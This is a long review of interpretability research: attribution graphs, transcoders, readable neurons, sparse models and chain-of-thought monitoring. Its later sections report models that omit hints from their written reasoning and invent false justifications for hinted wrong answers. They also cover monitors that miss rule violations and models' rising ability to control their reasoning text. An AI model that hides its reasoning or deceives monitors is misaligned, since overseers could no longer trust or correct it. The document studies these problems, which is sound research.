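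Swapping features gave the most direct evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that stood for California. In the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state would not have produced the capital of California. The method is similar to activation patching, but it transfers a few labelled features instead of a whole activation.

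Some of the other tests are weaker than they look. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. They also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which this procedure does not guarantee.

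The same method revealed an unfamiliar way of adding in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and later features combined the two into 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The tests supported the broad division into size and last digit but not the more detailed account of how the model gets the last digit.

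### What the graphs leave out

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but they found features for such planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

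The error terms contain much of the computation. For the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error was 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss over a whole graph can be larger, because errors enter at every layer. In one graph from the 18-layer model, features supplied about 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered most, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, and the other 39% began in error terms.

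Unusual text, which attackers often use, makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The transcoders had trained on ordinary text and predicted the model's activations poorly on scrambled text.

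Another limitation of fixing the attention patterns is that a graph can show what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it. In the "Harriet Vane" circuit, the second head finds the right word because "Harriet" came before it last time, and a graph would omit that kind of reason. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, the graph only linked the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks correct options, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers found many prompts on which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

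Graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because some feature was inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until features for familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, researchers have to find out why these features were inactive, but the graph doesn't include them unless someone thinks to add them.

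These omissions matter more than the successes in a security check. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed a problem.

### When the copy computes differently

Even a graph with small error terms describes the copy, which may compute the same activations differently from the original model. To check, researchers made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well how deleting the first would affect the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs therefore appear to be a fair guide to short chains of cause and effect but a poor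 guide to long ones.

Cross-layer transcoders may be biased towards short chains. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model builds up the signal step by step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step ones that behaved the same way, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. In the Dallas example, such a bias would cast more doubt on the direct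 link from Dallas to Austin than on the route through Texas, which the swap also supports.

Feature labels can mislead too. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing in the same *Circuits Updates* as Der and colleagues, describe two features that respond to the colour green and promote similar words. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes for green in web design, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for such a code.

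They then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could identify which of several similar features would change an answer. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it was given only the passages that activate each feature most, which is how researchers usually label features, and 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The test had only ten groups of features, but it suggests that a label based on example passages reveals little about what a feature does.

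### Human work and the size of models

Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. This is quick compared with starting a research project from scratch, but testing that understanding takes longer, and each graph covers only one token of one answer. A long answer can have a thousand tokens, and at an hour each, analyzing them would take one person about six months of full-time work.

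Sorting features into groups takes up part of that time. Dictionaries tend to split a concept across several features, which researchers must then regroup. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. None of the automatic sorting methods they tried handled every case. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since used language models to sort features, with useful results on 15 reference graphs from one model. The procedure does not account for where each feature sits in the model or how the features influence one another, both of which a person would consider.

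According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method. Free software now builds the graphs for open models, but most of this work uses small ones. *CodeCircuit* (2026) looks for signs of faulty code in the graphs of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. It keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, about a short paragraph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to images with the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

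Llama-70B, with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, appears to be the largest model of published size that researchers had traced by 2026. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) traced it using a transcoder dictionary with 65,536 features, trained on 100 million tokens. By comparison, researchers used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these still left a fifth of the activity unexplained. Anthropic's researchers have since followed connections between features in Claude Haiku 4.5. The company does not publish the size of its models, but both Haikus belong to its lightest line.

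### One behaviour, several circuits

Even with better transcoders, researchers could not be sure that an explanation is the only one that fits. For example, a network that must output "yes" if exactly one of two switches is on could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and answer "yes" if either is true. If the network contained circuits for both methods, a researcher could delete either circuit and the answers would stay correct. Each circuit would therefore pass the sufficiency test but look unnecessary.

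Researchers have studied this in tiny networks trained on such logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit fitted several interpretations. When they instead started with a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms matched the network's internal states and that one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

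A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour perfectly without being the only explanation, though this does not make every explanation arbitrary. In a network with two working methods, both circuits are real, and a full account would include both. Someone who only wants to predict or change the model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. Large models offer many more inputs and internal states for testing rival explanations, but they also have many more rival explanations, and nobody can list them all.

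A natural way to choose between candidate circuits is to look for the smallest, but this is computationally hard. A network of 100 parts has about 10^30 possible subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are intractable for simple feed-forward networks, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Many of these versions stay intractable even if researchers limit the size of the network or circuit, or accept an approximate answer. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about explaining minds through their neural circuits in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*.

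These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit in any network. A particular trained model may be much easier to analyze, and a small circuit can be useful even if a smaller one exists. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less demanding questions about circuits can be answered efficiently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated searches that give provable guarantees about the circuits they find.

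*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves an older and even stronger result. For circuits like those in neuroscience, finding the smallest set of neurons that can sustain a behaviour is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This result applies less directly to transformers because the proof relies on circuits that are themselves that hard to simulate, whereas anyone with the weights can easily run a transformer on a prompt.

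### A web agent that invents buttons

Most successful circuit studies concern one short prompt with one expected word, but agents act over many steps. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested how well the standard methods work on agents. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of possible actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

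Activation patching showed that the list of actions affected the model's choice. After the researchers corrupted the list with random noise, restoring one internal state raised the probability of the original choice by up to 0.36, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. But this did not show what about the list caused the model to choose wrongly. In half of the valid steps, corrupting the list made no difference because the model had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history.

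The team could not make matched pairs of prompts either, because valid and invalid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. When they deleted the valid action the model had chosen, it invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged too much to compare.

They also could not find a small set of parts responsible. Their best intervention strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened three feed-forward blocks. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

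A much simpler method worked better. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, ranked an invented action above a valid one about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction, at the point where the model begins to name the page element, corrected up to 85% of invented actions but spoiled 7% of valid ones. At those rates, it would correct about 28 and spoil about 5 in every 100 actions. However, when the researchers changed the list from the JSON data format to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and the correction much less effective. The direction evidently reflected the format of the list as well as the tendency to invent actions.

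Aghzal and colleagues studied one kind of failure in a fairly small model and did not build attribution graphs. Using graphs would still involve many of the same difficulties, because each graph covers one token of one step, and the agent seems to have formed its plan well before the token where the mistake appears. The researchers could predict the failure and often prevent it, but could not explain why the model invented the button.

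## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Both tools introduce errors, so it matters whether that belief was right. In 2026 several groups reported that the neurons of language models are much easier to read than most researchers had assumed. If they are right, the tools caused some of the difficulty in understanding these models.

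### Five features in two dimensions

The case for superposition rests largely on the tiny networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built for *Toy Models of Superposition*. One of them has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. If x lists the strengths of the five features, none of them negative, and the columns of the matrix W are five directions in a plane, the network computes

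h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and the constants b to bring x′ as close as possible to x, and errors on some features count for more than errors on others. When the features are usually active, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not store the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

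Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings are 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a small negative constant removes the 0.31s. The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together, because each of their readings falls to 0.19 while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

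The harm from such errors depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active half the time, two or more are active together in 81% of cases. If each is active a tenth of the time, this happens in only 8% of cases, and storing three extra features is worth the occasional mistake. Language seems to suit this scheme, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that real networks behave like noisy copies of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, though they thought it very unclear how far their toy results would apply to real networks.

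The features in this experiment were unrelated, so the network had no similarities to exploit. Real concepts overlap, and a real network can save space by grouping similar ones together.

A neuron that responds to several concepts is also weak evidence of superposition. Two features could lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can mix concepts without superposition.

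### Circuits made of neurons

Dictionary features had looked like better building blocks for circuits than neurons, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many of the comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately inside the block, but none acts on the individual entries of the output, so training has little reason to align concepts with those entries.

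They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept only the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs.

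Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of block outputs. Dictionary features still had a small advantage, which disappeared when the researchers estimated influence more accurately. About 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. They used their method to find 257 influential neurons, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude with transcoders. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its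 capital.

These circuits need no dictionary and contain no error terms, but they are still hard to read. The researchers left 234 of the 257 Dallas neurons out of their account. For the verb task, keeping about 80% of the behaviour took roughly 100,000 connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also holds attention patterns fixed, so, like attribution graphs, it doesn't explain how those patterns form.

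### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example of a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts is in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper presented these as unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper, rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026.

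Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the essay was later revised to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Almost any two pictures have something in common if one looks hard enough, so the label must predict which other pictures will activate the neuron. The V-shape label does seem to rule some out, since the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* notes that the neuron does not respond to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

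Retraining the network gave stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata added standard techniques that help deep networks learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, because in that case the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

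Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call the combination arbitrary.

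Sometimes the observer lacks the knowledge to see the connection between the inputs a neuron responds to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the debate, quotes an example of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained words with "pr".

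### Counting readable neurons

In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Cammarata changed both the tools and the standard, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

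The estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, is higher still. In current models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, roughly

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the running list, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can be strongly active in two directions, which Cammarata calls its poles and counts separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, with 2% to 4% not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

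Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on these numbers. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and how broadly one defines the job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

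A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, applies this test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model given the descriptions could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

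Random text is an easy comparison because it contains few near misses. Accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, and the error rate is the same for active and inactive passages, about five in six alarms will be false.

Predicting a neuron's activation on each word is harder. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's real activations and replaced the strong ones with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Weaker activations were harder to predict. The researchers argue that these matter little, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, as with the GPT-4 dictionary, and a rare behaviour might depend on weak activations without much effect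 on the average loss. The researchers also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

### What a neuron adds

Much of the earlier work labelled neurons by the text that activates them. Researchers can also study what a neuron does once it is active. Each neuron has a list of numbers w that is the same on every input, and it adds its activation times w to the running list. The activation therefore determines how much of w the neuron adds or subtracts.

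*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used this to reconsider three objections to neurons. One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John". An earlier automatic description, based on when the neuron is active, does not mention the name.

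The most familiar objection is that neurons mix concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still be active in many unrelated situations, as long as it contributes the same thing in each.

When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is evidence against another objection, that models represent concepts differently from layer to layer, so a label from one layer would be useless in the next.

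The remaining objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, was largely correct. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. However, most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionary features had the same weakness against probes, but neurons need no training beyond the model's own.

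### From single neurons to the whole model

Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain a model. Nanda worries most that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have understood all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more sets of three or four, so nobody can check the combinations one by one.

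Cammarata replies that neurons constrain one another, as the words in a crossword do. Once researchers know what most of a neuron's neighbours do, few explanations of that neuron still fit. Larger models also have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something as vague as deception, which probably has many smaller parts. He suggests that such mapping might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this idea highly speculative.

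Some evidence suggests that researchers can study neurons in combination. Arora and colleagues traced neurons through several steps of reasoning, and Tigges and colleagues described each neuron partly by which neurons drive it and which use its output. But these studies explain behaviours their researchers chose to examine, whereas a security check has to find combinations that nobody thought to look for. Readable neurons make that search easier but don't show when it is complete. Nanda called the essay interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability.

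### Training models to be readable

Developers could train models that are easier to interpret. An early attempt at Anthropic, SoLU, changed the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that this raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the change may have made some other features even harder to find.

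In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further and removed most of the connections in small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the most extreme models. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the running list, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

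On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector's output to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text. Unlike attribution graphs, this explanation covers why attention goes where it does.

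Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that a long list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a failure that nobody had seen, which is a clearer test than most explanations of language models have passed.

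*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model with 70 million weights.

Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama-70B has about a thousand times as many. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand also took about a day, and the researchers had chosen those three because they looked simple.

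The researchers hope to use readable models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one (a model with few zero weights), and small networks translate activations between the two in both directions at every layer. A researcher could then study a behaviour in the sparse copy. The results are preliminary, and the copy might compute the behaviour differently from the original, as a transcoder's replacement model can.

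In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the neurons instead of the weights. Their model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can contribute at each position. Descriptions of its neurons predicted with 87% accuracy which passages would activate them, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat".

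The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons to match it. Across 35 models, loss followed the approximate rule

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of neurons allowed to be active and M measures the width of the layer. By this rule, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. That would be affordable if it held for large models, but the rule comes from models that learned only simple stories.

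The researchers knew which directions the model used, so they could check whether other methods recovered them. For the directions that neurons write, transcoders reached an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. Even the transcoders were off by about 45 degrees on average, although the dictionary had exactly the right size.

The researchers also used the model to test superposition in a network trained on real text. They trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the layers of 8,192. Compression produced the kind of mixture that superposition predicts, with each neuron in the smaller block drawing most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, often with unrelated roles. One combined neurons for body parts, expressions of time and verbs that follow "they".

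This seems to conflict with Cammarata's small image networks, which learned broader concepts when they had less room. The difference may come from the training. Cammarata's networks were not trained to learn particular concepts, while the smaller block had to reproduce the fine distinctions of a layer eight times as wide. Superposition can therefore occur when a network has to preserve more distinctions than it has neurons. We don't yet know how often ordinary training puts a large language model in that position.

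## Explanations in words: written reasoning, self-reports and translated activations

Features, circuits and neurons need someone to interpret them, but language models can also produce explanations in plain sentences. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and they will answer questions about their internal state. Researchers have also trained models to translate activations into text. These explanations are easy to read but can be false, so much of the research concerns how to check them.

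### The hint test

A model generates its chain of thought like any other text, rather than by recording its computation, and then continues from it. The chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer without mentioning everything that influenced the answer.

In April 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39%.

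The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the models often made up false justifications for these answers. They mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

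The score also depends on the hint and on how responses are judged. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's own data, three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

### Hints that go unmentioned

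In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can describe everything that happens in a large network, and one that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test, mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and tried other tests on them. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed one of these. But passing shows only that the reasoning affects the answer, so a chain of thought that argues dishonestly for the hinted answer could pass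 the three-dots test.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, and let x′ and c′ be the same things with the hint added. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hinted answer normally has a probability of 0.10. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written under its influence gives 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. For the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…", the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The hint had helped to change the answer by shaping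 the written reasoning, although that reasoning never mentioned it.

The reply is less convincing on whether many omissions of a hint are a matter of brevity. To support this claim, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, the estimate rose to almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference in the small models. Even the near-90% figure is weak evidence, because a model that mentions the hint only one time in eight would have a 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or 88%, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. A person checking a model also normally has only the one text that it wrote.

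### Faithful and monitorable

An accurate account of a model's reasoning can still omit the hint that a reader needs to know about. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect or predict a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes training three open models to reason more briefly. Faithfulness mostly fell, but their shorter written reasoning usually remained about as useful for predicting their answers to related questions. Where it became less useful, the loss depended on how much the training had compressed the reasoning, not on its final length.

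In December 2025 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The opposite happened in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, so this one result is weak evidence. One possibility is that plausible explanations in the chain of thought made the monitor less likely to flag violations.

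*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches the harm, but a weak monitor can miss it even if the text contains the evidence.

### Control over the reasoning text

A model that could control its chain of thought could leave out anything incriminating. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models for this ability. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters. The test is a proxy, based on the idea that a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

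OpenAI reported success rates of 0.1% to 15.4% for the current frontier models in the test. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%, and that the models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. The models failed despite understanding the instructions. For example, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, remarked on its mistake and then used it four more times.

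Longer reasoning was harder to control, and reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Habit seems to be part of the reason, since *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that models usually begin with their stock phrases even though an instruction makes compliant openings more likely. OpenAI considered the low scores reassuring but admitted it did not know why they were low or whether they would stay low.

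The scores rose within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares chains of thought of similar length because length strongly affects the score. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The 15.4% from March is not for a single range of lengths, so it is not directly comparable with the 60.9%. The UK institute's own test also found a steep rise, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for GPT-6 Astra.

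A model's ability to control its written reasoning does not show that it is deceptive. In some of OpenAI's tests of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the models with more control were no better at getting past monitors, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no sign that GPT-6 Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If a task requires the model to reason in writing, a monitor can still read that reasoning.

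### Less reasoning in writing

Fewer tasks require models to write out their reasoning, which makes monitoring harder. OpenAI attributes most of GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to shorter, less informative chains of thought. When the model wrote at length, its monitorability mostly recovered.

The UK institute measured how hard a competition mathematics problem can be before a model that writes no reasoning fails half the time. It expresses difficulty in minutes, and GPT-6 Astra reached 30.9, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that GPT-6 Astra's figure may be too high if the training data contained some of the problems.

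A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing each token. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue computing over many tokens. A better-trained model may fit more steps into the same layers and need to write less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, even if nobody intends it and no model tries to hide anything.

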